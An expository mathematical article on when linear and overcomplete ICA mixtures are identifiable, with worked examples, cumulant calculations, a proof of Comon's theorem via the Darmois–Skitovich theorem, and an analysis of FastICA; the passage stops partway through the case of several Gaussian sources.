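# Identifiability of linear and overcomplete independent component analysis

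## What does ICA assume, and what does it mean for a mixture to be identifiable?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for finding hidden signals, called sources, when only weighted sums of them are observable. It assumes that the sources are statistically independent of one another, but not that the weights are known. Researchers have used it to separate voices in sound recordings, pick out components of brain activity from scalp electrodes, and find the building blocks of natural images.

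The standard illustration is the cocktail-party problem, which Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, set out with two speakers and two microphones. Write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two voices at some instant and $x_1$ and $x_2$ for what the microphones record:

$$x_1 = a_{11}s_1 + a_{12}s_2, \qquad x_2 = a_{21}s_1 + a_{22}s_2.$$

The four weights depend on how far each speaker stands from each microphone. If we knew them, we could solve the two equations for the voices. The recordings alone don't determine the weights, because every invertible choice of weights gives some pair of signals that would reproduce the recordings exactly. ICA rests on the claim that assuming the voices are independent is nearly always enough to single out the right choice.

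ICA began in 1982, when Jutten, Jeanny Hérault and B. Ans were discussing with neuroscientists how vertebrates decode motion, as Jutten recalls in *Separation of sources* (2024). Two types of nerve fibre carry signals from a moving joint, each with a different mixture of the joint's position and speed, so the brain must separate the two. Jutten argues that position at any single instant gives no information about speed at that instant, even though speed is the derivative of position. ICA requires only this form of independence. The group published an algorithm in 1985 but did not prove that its solution was unique or that it converged. In *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, Comon (1994) defined ICA as the search for the linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between the components. He used the Darmois–Skitovich theorem on independent sums to prove that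 an invertible mixture has a unique solution exactly when at most one source is Gaussian.

### The model, and what no data can settle

With $m$ sources and $d$ observed dimensions, the model is

$$x = As = a_1s_1 + a_2s_2 + \dots + a_ms_m.$$

The vector $s$ holds the sources, $x$ holds the observations, and the mixing matrix $A$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns. The column $a_j$ is the direction along which source $j$ enters the data. We assume from here on, without loss of generality, that all variables have mean zero, because we can subtract the average from the data. The basic model has no noise, echoes or time delays.

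A worked example from Hyvärinen and Oja makes the geometry visible. Let both sources be uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, a range that gives them variance one, and let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pair $(s_1, s_2)$ fills a square evenly. The pair $(x_1, x_2)$ fills a parallelogram whose edges run along the columns of $A$, namely $(2,2)$ and $(3,1)$. The mixed variables are dependent because when $x_1$ reaches its maximum, both sources must be at their maximum too, which determines $x_2$. One could read the mixing matrix off a scatter plot by looking for the edges. This method works only for uniform sources, but it shows that the shape of the data can contain information about $A$.

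Nothing in the parallelogram marks one edge as belonging to the "first" source. Measurements also can't distinguish a source $s_1$ with column $(2,2)$ from a source half as large with column $(4,4)$, because the products of source and column are equal. At the party, a loud voice that reaches both microphones faintly is indistinguishable from a quiet voice that reaches them strongly.

Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, give the general argument in one line. Take any permutation matrix $P$, which reorders columns, and any diagonal matrix $D$ with nonzero entries, which rescales them. Set $B = APD$ and $r = D^{-1}P^{\mathsf T}s$. Then

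$$Br = APD\,D^{-1}P^{\mathsf T}s = As,$$

and the entries of $r$ are still independent, since they are the old sources in a new order and on new scales. The two descriptions agree on every observation, so more data cannot help.

A mixture is identifiable if the distribution of $x$ determines $A$ up to the order and scale of its columns. This means that if another matrix $B$ and other independent sources $r$ produce the same distribution, $B$ has the same columns as $A$, possibly reordered and rescaled. The definition assumes that the distribution is known exactly, as it would be with unlimited data. It does not cover how accurately $A$ can be estimated from a finite sample, or whether a practical algorithm can find it.

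The usual convention gives every source unit variance, which moves the scale into the columns of $A$. The sign remains undetermined because $-s_j$ has the same variance as $s_j$. For two sources, this leaves eight equivalent matrices (two column orders, and two signs for each column). Hyvärinen and Oja call the sign ambiguity insignificant in most applications. This is mostly true, but it matters when interpreting a column, whose direction is known only up to sign.

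### Independence is stronger than zero correlation

Two variables are independent if their joint density is the product of their separate densities, $p(y_1, y_2) = p_1(y_1)\,p_2(y_2)$. It follows that

$$E[h_1(y_1)\,h_2(y_2)] = E[h_1(y_1)]\;E[h_2(y_2)]$$

for all functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ with finite expectations, where $E$ denotes the expected value. Zero correlation requires this equation only for $h_1(y) = h_2(y) = y$, which is a single condition where independence imposes infinitely many.

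Hyvärinen and Oja use a distribution on four points to show that uncorrelated variables can be dependent. Let $(y_1, y_2)$ equal $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, each with probability one quarter. Both variables have mean zero and their product is always zero, so they are uncorrelated. But they are dependent, since whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. Independence would require $E[y_1^2y_2^2] = E[y_1^2]\,E[y_2^2]$, but the left side is $0$ and the right side is $1/4$.

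Rotating the four points by 45 degrees moves them to the corners of a square, and the new coordinates are two independent fair coin flips. So the original pair was an ICA mixture, with the coin flips as sources and a rotation as the mixing matrix. The covariance matrix is one half times the identity both before and after the rotation, so a method that uses only covariances cannot distinguish the mixed data from the unmixed.

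### Whitening leaves a rotation

The same thing happens in every square mixture, that is, whenever there are as many sources as observed dimensions. Suppose $A$ is square and invertible and the sources have variance one. Independent sources are uncorrelated, so $E[ss^{\mathsf T}] = I$, the identity matrix, and the covariance matrix of the data is

$$C = E[xx^{\mathsf T}] = A\,E[ss^{\mathsf T}]\,A^{\mathsf T} = AA^{\mathsf T}.$$

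Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that turns this covariance into the identity. One way to do it is to write $C = EDE^{\mathsf T}$, where in this formula $E$ holds the eigenvectors of $C$ and $D$ its eigenvalues, and to multiply the data by $C^{-1/2} = ED^{-1/2}E^{\mathsf T}$. The whitened data are $\tilde x = C^{-1/2}As = \tilde As$, a mixture of the same sources with a new matrix $\tilde A = C^{-1/2}A$. This new matrix satisfies

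$$\tilde A\tilde A^{\mathsf T} = C^{-1/2}AA^{\mathsf T}C^{-1/2} = C^{-1/2}\,C\,C^{-1/2} = I,$$

so $\tilde A$ is orthogonal: it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. A general $d \times d$ matrix has $d^2$ free entries and an orthogonal one has $d(d-1)/2$ degrees of freedom, so whitening removes a little more than half of the unknowns. In two dimensions one angle remains. In a hundred dimensions 4,950 remain.

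In the example with two uniform sources,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 13 & 7 \\ 7 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde A = \frac{1}{\sqrt{26}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $\tilde A$ are perpendicular and have length one, as they should. But computing them required knowing $A$. From the covariance alone, any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors would have done equally well, because for every orthogonal matrix $Q$

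$$(AQ)(AQ)^{\mathsf T} = AQQ^{\mathsf T}A^{\mathsf T} = AA^{\mathsf T} = C.$$

All the matrices $AQ$ share one covariance, and the covariance therefore carries no information about which rotation is the right one.

This is why principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the eigenvectors of $C$ as its directions, is not enough to find the columns of $A$. Comon points out that PCA can impose independence only up to second order and consequently returns orthogonal directions, whereas the ICA model does not require the columns of $A$ to be orthogonal. In the example, the columns point at angles of 45 and about 18 degrees. The leading principal component points at about 30 degrees, between the two, and the other is at a right angle to it, close to neither column. Whitening the data first does not help, because every direction in whitened data has variance one and PCA cannot distinguish between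 them. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle explain in *An introduction to independent component analysis* that ICA removes the rotational freedom of PCA by requiring independence rather than just uncorrelatedness.

### Cumulants and kurtosis

To fix the rotation one needs statistics beyond the covariance. The most complete description is the characteristic function, $\varphi_x(u) = E[\exp(i\,u^{\mathsf T}x)]$, where $i$ is the imaginary unit and $u$ is a vector of $d$ real numbers. It always exists, and it determines the distribution of $x$ completely. It also suits mixtures well. Since $u^{\mathsf T}x$ is the sum of the terms $(u^{\mathsf T}a_j)s_j$ and these are independent, the expectation splits into a product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

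$$\log\varphi_x(u) = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\varphi_{s_j}(u^{\mathsf T}a_j) \quad\text{for } u \text{ near } 0.$$

Wang and Seigal build their proofs on this identity. It reduces the identifiability question to whether two essentially different sets of columns can produce the same function on the left. The identity does not require the mixture to be square.

Cumulants are the coefficients of a closely related logarithm. For a single variable $y$, the moment generating function is $E[e^{ty}]$, and the $k$-th cumulant $\kappa_k$ is the coefficient of $t^k/k!$ in the power series of $\log E[e^{ty}]$. For a variable with mean zero,

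$$\kappa_2 = E[y^2], \qquad \kappa_3 = E[y^3], \qquad \kappa_4 = E[y^4] - 3\,(E[y^2])^2.$$

If $y$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\log E[e^{ty}] = \sigma^2t^2/2$. This power series in $t$ has no higher-order terms, so all Gaussian cumulants above order two are zero.

Several variables have joint cumulants, defined by the same logarithm with several arguments, and these vanish when the variables are independent. One of the fourth-order joint cumulants of a pair with mean zero is

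$$E[y_1^2y_2^2] - E[y_1^2]\,E[y_2^2] - 2\,(E[y_1y_2])^2.$$

For the four-point distribution it equals $-1/4$, so it registers the dependence that the correlation missed.

Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant of a variable scaled to variance one, or $E[y^4] - 3$. A variable is super-Gaussian if its excess kurtosis is positive and sub-Gaussian if it is negative. Super-Gaussian densities typically have a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, while sub-Gaussian densities tend to be flat or have several peaks. The Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, is the usual super-Gaussian example.

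| Distribution, scaled to variance one | Fourth moment | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flip (±1) | 1 | −2 |
| Uniform | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 0 |
| Laplace | 6 | 3 |

The coin flip has the lowest possible excess kurtosis, and there is no upper limit. Rarely active sources have very high values. For example, a source that is zero 99 percent of the time and Gaussian otherwise has a value of 297.

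The fourth cumulant is useful for unmixing because it adds over independent variables and is multiplied by $\alpha^4$ when a variable is multiplied by $\alpha$. In the whitened uniform example, projecting the data onto a unit vector at angle $\theta$ from the first column of $\tilde A$ gives, up to sign, $\cos\theta\,s_1 + \sin\theta\,s_2$. The variance of this projection is $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ at every angle. Its excess kurtosis is $-1.2\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$, which ranges from $-1.2$ when the vector lies along a column to $-0.6$ halfway between the columns. The excess kurtosis therefore depends on the angle even though the variance does not. If both sources were Gaussian, the excess kurtosis would be zero at every angle.

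Kurtosis is an imperfect measure of non-Gaussianity because some non-Gaussian distributions have an excess kurtosis of zero, though Hyvärinen and Oja consider them very rare. In practice, it is also hard to estimate, since a few extreme observations can dominate an average of fourth powers. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001) warn in their textbook *Independent Component Analysis* that estimating higher-order cumulants reliably takes many more samples than estimating covariances.

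### More sources than dimensions

A mixture is overcomplete when it has more sources than observed dimensions ($m > d$). The smallest interesting case is three people talking in front of two microphones. Whitening still gives $\tilde A\tilde A^{\mathsf T} = I$, but this now makes only the rows of $\tilde A$ orthonormal. In the microphone example, the three columns lie in a plane, so they cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

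Overcomplete mixtures also separate two tasks that the square case runs together. With a square invertible $A$, finding the matrix amounts to finding the sources, since $s = A^{-1}x$. Now consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The source values $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ both produce the observation $(1,1)$, so source recovery, which means computing the source values behind one observation, requires more than knowing the mixing matrix $A$ exactly. Wang and Seigal point out that the matrix may still be recoverable when the sources are not, and "identifiable" always refers to the matrix.

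The overcomplete case matters for the study of neural networks. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network layer computes for one input or token (a word or piece of a word). A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, usually as a direction in activation space. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not orthogonal. If an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, then it has the form $x = As$ with $m$ greater than $d$. The dominant tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes a widely used set of SAEs for the small language model GPT-2 small with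 24,576 entries each, about 32 times the dimension of the activations. *ICA Lens* (2026) proposes ICA as a lighter alternative to SAEs, though it has so far received much less attention. Many different dictionaries might rebuild the activations accurately, so an accurate one need not contain the directions the network uses. An identifiability theorem could rule out such alternatives if the strengths of different features are independent, but that is a strong assumption for properties of text.

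## Why are Gaussian sources the only obstacle when there are no more sources than dimensions?

Whitening a square mixture leaves an unknown rotation. The covariance cannot determine this rotation, but the independence of the sources can, because a rotation that mixes independent sources makes them dependent unless they are Gaussian. Statisticians proved this in 1953, and Comon's identifiability theorem follows from it in a few lines.

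### Mixing creates dependence unless the sources are Gaussian

The simplest case is the sum and difference of two independent variables. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent coin flips with values $\pm1$. If $s_1 + s_2$ equals 2, then $s_1 - s_2$ must be 0, so the sum and difference are dependent. Mark Kac in 1939 and Sergei Bernstein in 1941 proved that the sum and difference of two independent variables can be independent only if both variables are Gaussian.

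When the variances are finite, the proof is short. Write $\psi_j = \log\varphi_{s_j}$ for the log characteristic function of source $j$, which exists near zero. The joint characteristic function of the sum and the difference is $\varphi_{s_1}(u+v)\,\varphi_{s_2}(u-v)$. If the sum and the difference are independent, it is also a function of $u$ times a function of $v$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\psi_1(u+v) + \psi_2(u-v) = g_1(u) + g_2(v).$$

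Differentiating once in $u$ and once in $v$ eliminates the right side and leaves $\psi_1''(u+v) = \psi_2''(u-v)$. Since $u+v$ and $u-v$ can vary separately, both second derivatives must equal the same constant. Hence $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are quadratic, and only Gaussian variables (or constants) have quadratic log characteristic functions.

The link between independence and Gaussianity is older than these proofs. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, trace it to James Clerk Maxwell, who met it in the 19th century while studying the velocities of molecules. Georges Darmois and V. P. Skitovich, working independently, extended the result in 1953 to any number of variables and any weights. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be independent and let

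$$y_1 = \alpha_1s_1 + \dots + \alpha_ns_n, \qquad y_2 = \beta_1s_1 + \dots + \beta_ns_n.$$

By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, if $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent, then every source that appears in both sums (every $s_j$ with $\alpha_j\beta_j \neq 0$) is Gaussian or constant.

The proof starts from the same kind of equation. Factorising the joint characteristic function of $y_1$ and $y_2$ in two ways and taking logarithms gives, for small $u$ and $v$,

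$$\sum_{j}\psi_j(\alpha_ju + \beta_jv) = g_1(u) + g_2(v).$$

If a source appears in only one of the sums, its term depends on $u$ alone or on $v$ alone, so we can move it to the right side. Suppose $k$ sources remain on the left, and assume for now that no two of their weight pairs $(\alpha_j, \beta_j)$ are proportional.

We would like to differentiate again, but the sources may have no variance, in which case $\psi_j$ need not have a second derivative. Finite differences avoid the problem. For a shift $h = (h_1, h_2)$ of the point $(u,v)$, define

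$$\Delta_hF(u,v) = F(u+h_1,\, v+h_2) - F(u,v).$$

To isolate $\psi_1$, choose a shift with $\alpha_2h_1 + \beta_2h_2 = 0$. This leaves the argument of $\psi_2$ unchanged, so taking the difference eliminates the $\psi_2$ term. It does change the argument of $\psi_1$, because the two weight pairs are not proportional. Do the same for each of the other sources. Then shift $u$ alone to eliminate $g_2$, and $v$ alone to eliminate $g_1$. After $k-1$ differences for the other sources and two for the right side, what remains is

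$$\Delta_{c_1}\Delta_{c_2}\cdots\Delta_{c_{k+1}}\psi_1 = 0,$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_{k+1}$ are the amounts by which the shifts move the argument of $\psi_1$. Rescaling the shifts gives these amounts any small values we like.

Each difference lowers the degree of a polynomial by one, just as a derivative does. Maurice Fréchet showed in 1909 that polynomials are the only continuous functions that repeated differences reduce to zero in this way, so $\psi_1$ is a polynomial of degree at most $k$. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) proves a local version by averaging the function over short intervals to show that it is smooth, and then differentiating. The shifts must be free to vary, because a sine wave with period one has zero difference when the shift is one, yet it is not a polynomial.

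The characteristic function of $s_1$ is therefore the exponential of a polynomial near zero. Józef Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939 that this is possible only if the polynomial has degree two or less. For example, $\exp(-t^4)$ cannot be a characteristic function, even near zero. Its second derivative at zero is 0, so the variable would have zero variance and be constant, but the characteristic function of a constant has absolute value 1 everywhere. The general proof extends the characteristic function to complex arguments. The exponential of a polynomial of degree $n$ grows fastest along $n$ equally spaced directions in the complex plane. A characteristic function can grow fastest only along the two halves of the imaginary axis, so $n$ is at most 2. A polynomial of degree two gives a Gaussian, and a lower degree gives a constant.

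If the weight pairs $(\alpha_1, \beta_1)$ and $(\alpha_2, \beta_2)$ are proportional, every shift that eliminates $s_2$ also eliminates $s_1$. We can then treat $\alpha_1s_1 + \alpha_2s_2$ as a single source, which is Gaussian by the same argument. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if a sum of independent variables is Gaussian, each variable is Gaussian or constant, which completes the proof.

Cramér's theorem is consistent with the central limit theorem, under which sums of many independent variables approach a Gaussian even when the variables themselves are not Gaussian. Pavan and Miranda explain that the central limit theorem concerns a limit, whereas Cramér's theorem concerns the exact distribution of a finite sum. A finite sum of independent non-Gaussian variables can come very close to a Gaussian but is never exactly Gaussian.

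### Comon's theorem

Suppose that $As$ and $Br$ have the same distribution, where $A$ and $B$ are square and invertible, and $s$ and $r$ each have independent, non-constant entries. We want to know whether $B$ can differ from $A$ by more than the order and scale of its columns. Let $M = B^{-1}A$ and $y = Ms$. Then $y = B^{-1}As$ has the same distribution as $B^{-1}Br = r$, so the entries of $y$ are independent.

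If column $j$ of $M$ has nonzero entries in two different rows, then $s_j$ contributes to two different entries of $y$. These entries are independent, so $s_j$ is Gaussian by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If no source is Gaussian, every column of $M$ therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, and because $M$ is invertible, these entries lie in different rows. So $M$ only reorders and rescales the sources, and since $A = BM$, $A$ and $B$ have the same columns up to order and scale.

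A single Gaussian source, say $s_1$, does not prevent identifiability. The other columns of $M$ still have one nonzero entry each, in different rows, and together they leave one row free. For $M$ to be invertible, column 1 must have a nonzero entry in the free row. If it had another nonzero entry, the two corresponding entries of $y$ would share only $s_1$. With unit-variance sources, their covariance would be the product of the two entries of column 1, which is nonzero, so they could not be independent.

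As Forré notes, it is enough to assume that $s$ has at most one Gaussian entry, because $r$ must then have the same number. The proof uses independence only between pairs of entries of $y$, so an algorithm can stop once its outputs are pairwise independent. By Comon's theorem, they are then mutually independent. The sources must still be mutually independent, since the proof factorises their joint characteristic function.

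There is a more direct proof, published in *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, which uses second derivatives instead of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. The idea also explains why the limit is one Gaussian source rather than none. Assume whitened data, so that $M$ is orthogonal, with columns $m_1, \dots, m_d$. The log characteristic function of $y$ is $\sum_j\psi_j(m_j^{\mathsf T}u)$, and its matrix of second derivatives is

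$$M\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\psi_1''(m_1^{\mathsf T}u), \dots, \psi_d''(m_d^{\mathsf T}u)\big)\,M^{\mathsf T}.$$

If the entries of $y$ are independent, this matrix is diagonal for every small $u$. The columns of $M$ are its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $\psi_j''$. When the eigenvalues are all different, the eigenvectors must lie along the coordinate axes, so $M$ only reorders the sources and changes their signs. A Gaussian source of variance one has $\psi'' = -1$ at every point, while for a non-Gaussian source $\psi''$ varies with $u$. We can therefore choose a $u$ at which all the eigenvalues differ, unless two sources are Gaussian, because their eigenvalues both stay at $-1$.

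### Two Gaussian sources

With two Gaussian sources, the mixing matrix $A$ is ambiguous. Two independent standard Gaussians have a joint density proportional to $\exp(-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2)$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the pair therefore leaves its distribution unchanged, and the rotated variables are again independent. If $Q$ is the rotation, then $As = (AQ^{\mathsf T})(Qs)$, so $A$ and $AQ^{\mathsf T}$ are both valid mixing matrices for the same data.

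In the earlier two-source example, the sources were uniform, and the edges of the parallelogram revealed the columns of the mixing matrix, $(2,2)$ and $(3,1)$. If the sources are Gaussian instead, a rotation by 45 degrees gives the columns $(5,3)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ without changing the distribution of the data. Other angles give other pairs, which cannot be distinguished with any amount of data. With more sources, the same rotation mixes the two Gaussian columns and leaves the others unchanged. Wang and Seigal point out that the construction also works when there are more sources than dimensions.

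Together, the two arguments give Comon's theorem in full. A square invertible mixture is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. (What remains determined when several are Gaussian is a separate question.)

### Fewer sources than dimensions

Suppose two people speak in front of three microphones. The mixing matrix has three rows and two columns, and the recordings lie in a plane inside three-dimensional space. In general, if $A$ has $m < d$ linearly independent columns, the data fill an $m$-dimensional subspace, which the covariance matrix reveals because its rank is $m$. Let the columns of $U$ be an orthonormal basis of that subspace. Then

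$$U^{\mathsf T}x = (U^{\mathsf T}A)\,s,$$

and $U^{\mathsf T}A$ is a square invertible matrix. Comon's theorem determines its columns up to order and scale, and multiplying by $U$ returns the columns of $A$. A competing matrix $B$ cannot escape by using a different subspace, since Forré shows that two descriptions of the same data must have the same column space.

This works only if the columns of the mixing matrix are linearly independent. Three columns that lie in one plane produce planar data even with a hundred microphones, so the problem has three sources in two dimensions. The number of sources must be compared with the dimension of the space the data fill, which may be much smaller than the number of measurements.

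### Rotating two Laplace sources

The theorem guarantees that a wrong rotation leaves some dependence, and for most distributions it already shows up in the fourth-order cumulants. Take two independent sources of variance one with excess kurtoses $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, and rotate them by an angle $\theta$:

$$y_1 = \cos\theta\,s_1 - \sin\theta\,s_2, \qquad y_2 = \sin\theta\,s_1 + \cos\theta\,s_2.$$

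The correlation is $\cos\theta\sin\theta - \sin\theta\cos\theta = 0$ at every angle. Joint cumulants are linear in each argument, and those that mix $s_1$ with $s_2$ are zero. The joint cumulant with $p$ copies of $y_1$ and $q = 4-p$ copies of $y_2$ is therefore

$$\cos^p\theta\,\sin^q\theta\;\kappa_1 + (-\sin\theta)^p\cos^q\theta\;\kappa_2.$$

This gives three cross-cumulants:

$$\begin{aligned}
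\mathrm{cum}(y_1,y_1,y_2,y_2) &= \sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta\,(\kappa_1+\kappa_2),\\
\mathrm{cum}(y_1,y_1,y_1,y_2) &= \sin\theta\cos\theta\,(\kappa_1\cos^2\theta - \kappa_2\sin^2\theta),\\
\mathrm{cum}(y_1,y_2,y_2,y_2) &= \sin\theta\cos\theta\,(\kappa_1\sin^2\theta - \kappa_2\cos^2\theta).
\end{aligned}$$

Laplace sources have $\kappa_1 = \kappa_2 = 3$. At 30 degrees, $\cos^2\theta = 3/4$ and $\sin^2\theta = 1/4$, so $\mathrm{cum}(y_1,y_1,y_2,y_2) = \tfrac{3}{16}\times 6 = 1.125$. This makes $E[y_1^2y_2^2]$ equal to 2.125, whereas independence would require 1. Although $y_1$ and $y_2$ are uncorrelated, their squares have a correlation of about 0.29, so when $y_1$ is far from zero, $y_2$ also tends to be far from zero.

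| Angle | Correlation of $y_1$ and $y_2$ | $\mathrm{cum}(y_1,y_1,y_2,y_2)$ | $\mathrm{cum}(y_1,y_1,y_1,y_2)$ | Excess kurtosis of $y_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 15° | 0 | 0.375 | 0.650 | 2.625 |
| 30° | 0 | 1.125 | 0.650 | 1.875 |
| 45° | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

No single cross-cumulant is a sufficient test. At 45 degrees, $\mathrm{cum}(y_1,y_1,y_1,y_2)$ is zero for two Laplace sources even though they are equally mixed. If one source has excess kurtosis 1 and the other $-1$, $\mathrm{cum}(y_1,y_1,y_2,y_2)$ is zero at every angle. But all three cross-cumulants can be zero together only at multiples of 90 degrees, unless both kurtoses are zero. At any other angle, $\sin\theta\cos\theta \neq 0$, so $\mathrm{cum}(y_1,y_1,y_2,y_2) = 0$ requires $\kappa_1 = -\kappa_2$. Setting the other two to zero and adding them gives $\kappa_1 = \kappa_2$, so both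 kurtoses must be zero.

### From the theorem to an algorithm

If at most one source is Gaussian, the theorem guarantees that any linear transformation of the data that produces independent outputs recovers the sources, up to order and scale. Source separation therefore reduces to searching for such a transformation. Whitening determines it except for a rotation. Finding the rotation requires a contrast function, a quantity computed from the rotated data that reaches its best value when the outputs are the sources.

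The Laplace example suggests one. As the cross-cumulants grow, the kurtosis of $y_1$ falls, and the two changes balance exactly. For every angle and every pair of kurtoses (writing $\kappa(y)$ for excess kurtosis),

$$\kappa(y_1)^2 + \kappa(y_2)^2 + 6c_{22}^2 + 4c_{31}^2 + 4c_{13}^2 = \kappa_1^2 + \kappa_2^2,$$

where $c_{pq}$ is the cross-cumulant with $p$ copies of $y_1$ and $q$ of $y_2$. Making the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible, as measured by the sum of their squared kurtoses, is therefore the same as making the cross-cumulants as small as possible. Comon arrived at cumulant-based criteria from a different direction, by expanding the mutual information between the outputs, which is zero only when they are independent.

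One can also look for the sources one at a time. Projecting the whitened data $\tilde x = \tilde As$ onto a unit vector $w$ gives $w^{\mathsf T}\tilde x = \sum_jq_js_j$, where $q = \tilde A^{\mathsf T}w$ also has length one. The excess kurtosis of this projection is $\sum_jq_j^4\kappa_j$. Since the squares $q_j^2$ add up to one, the fourth powers add up to less than one unless a single $q_j$ is $\pm1$. Forré uses this to prove that the projection's absolute kurtosis is largest exactly when the projection is a source with the largest absolute kurtosis. Every other source with nonzero kurtosis gives a local maximum.

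FastICA, an algorithm that Aapo Hyvärinen developed in Helsinki, finds these maxima by repeating two steps:

$$w \leftarrow E\big[\tilde x\,(w^{\mathsf T}\tilde x)^3\big] - 3w, \qquad w \leftarrow \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

In practice, an average over the data replaces the expectation. Miettinen (2017) derives the rule by taking an infinitely long step along the gradient of the kurtosis, and remarks that it has no theoretical guarantees but works in practice. If the expectations are exact, though, we can work out what it does. Expressed in terms of $q$, the first step is simply

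$$q_j \leftarrow \kappa_j\,q_j^3.$$

Cubing enlarges the differences between the coordinates, so one coordinate dominates after a few rounds. If the algorithm starts 30 degrees away from a Laplace source, the ratio $q_2/q_1$ is 0.577. Each round cubes this ratio, so the angle shrinks to 10.9 degrees after one round, 0.41 degrees after two and 0.00002 degrees after three. The rule fails only at exact ties, such as a start at 45 degrees between the two Laplace sources, or when every source that contributes to the projection has zero kurtosis. To find the next source, one runs the algorithm again and, at each round, removes from $w$ its components along the directions already found, which is valid because the columns of $\tilde A$ are perpendicular.

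Because kurtosis is so sensitive to extreme observations, FastICA usually replaces the cube with another function $g$:

$$w \leftarrow E\big[\tilde x\,g(w^{\mathsf T}\tilde x)\big] - E\big[g'(w^{\mathsf T}\tilde x)\big]\,w,$$

followed by the same normalisation. Choosing $g(y) = y^3$ gives back the kurtosis rule. A common alternative is $g(y) = \tanh(y)$, which levels off for large values, so that outliers have limited influence. Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, showed that almost any error function yields a usable contrast function, including ones that are robust to outliers.

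Another approach, maximum likelihood, assumes a density for each source and adjusts the unmixing matrix to make the data as probable as possible. Forré analyses a gradient algorithm of this kind and finds the same limit as in the identifiability theorem. If the assumed densities are correct, the true solution is a stable resting point exactly when at most one source is Gaussian. With two Gaussian sources of equal variance, the algorithm does not correct a small rotation of the pair.

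### Non-Gaussian does not mean non-zero kurtosis

Comon's theorem requires non-Gaussian sources, which is a weaker condition than non-zero excess kurtosis. Forré gives the example of a source that equals $\sqrt3$ or $-\sqrt3$ with probability one sixth each, and zero otherwise. This source is not Gaussian, but its variance is 1 and its fourth moment is 3, as for a standard Gaussian, so its excess kurtosis is zero.

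For two independent sources of this kind, all fourth-order cross-cumulants vanish at every angle, so the update in the kurtosis version of FastICA returns the zero vector from any starting point. The mixture is still identifiable, and the dependence appears at order six. Each source has a sixth cumulant of $-6$, and after a rotation by 30 degrees the joint cumulant with four copies of $y_1$ and two of $y_2$ is $-1.125$. The dependence is also visible without cumulants, because the largest value of $y_1$ determines $y_2$, as the largest value of $x_1$ determined $x_2$ in the uniform example.

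A different $g$ solves the problem in this case. When $w$ already points at a source $s$, the general update multiplies $w$ by $E[s\,g(s)] - E[g'(s)]$. For a standard Gaussian, this difference is zero for every smooth $g$ for which the expectations exist, which is how the theorem's obstacle appears in the algorithm. For a non-Gaussian source, the difference can still be zero by coincidence, as it is here with $g(s) = s^3$. With $g = \tanh$ it is about $-0.16$, so the algorithm can find the three-point source.

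Identifiability doesn't require the sources to have moments. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that it has no mean, variance or kurtosis, so a mixture of two Cauchy sources cannot be whitened in the usual way. The finite-difference proof still applies because it doesn't use moments, so the distribution of the mixture determines the mixing matrix.

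## What can be recovered when several sources are Gaussian?

Two Gaussian sources make a mixture unidentifiable, but only their own columns of the mixing matrix are ambiguous. If 98 of 100 sources are non-Gaussian, the distribution of the data still determines their columns up to order and scale. In a square mixture, it also determines the plane that the two Gaussian columns span, which leaves a single unknown angle.

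### The limits of the ambiguity

The square case extends the proof of Comon's theorem. Take $A$, $B$ and $M = B^{-1}A$ as in that proof, with all sources scaled to variance one. The outputs $y = Ms$ are independent, and each column of $M$ that belongs to a non-Gaussian source has exactly one nonzero entry, with these entries in different rows. List the non-Gaussian sources $s_N$ first and the Gaussian sources $s_G$ last, and reorder the rows of $M$ (and the columns of $B$) to match. Then

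$$M = \begin{pmatrix} D & K \\ 0 & R \end{pmatrix},$$

where $D$ is diagonal and $R$ is invertible because $M$ is. The lower outputs are $Rs_G$ and the upper ones are $Ds_N + Ks_G$. Since they are independent, their covariance $KR^{\mathsf T}$ is zero, and because $R$ is invertible, $K$ must be zero. The lower outputs are also independent of one another and have variance one, so $RR^{\mathsf T} = I$. The equation $A = BM$ therefore splits in two:

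$$A_N = B_ND, \qquad A_G = B_GR.$$

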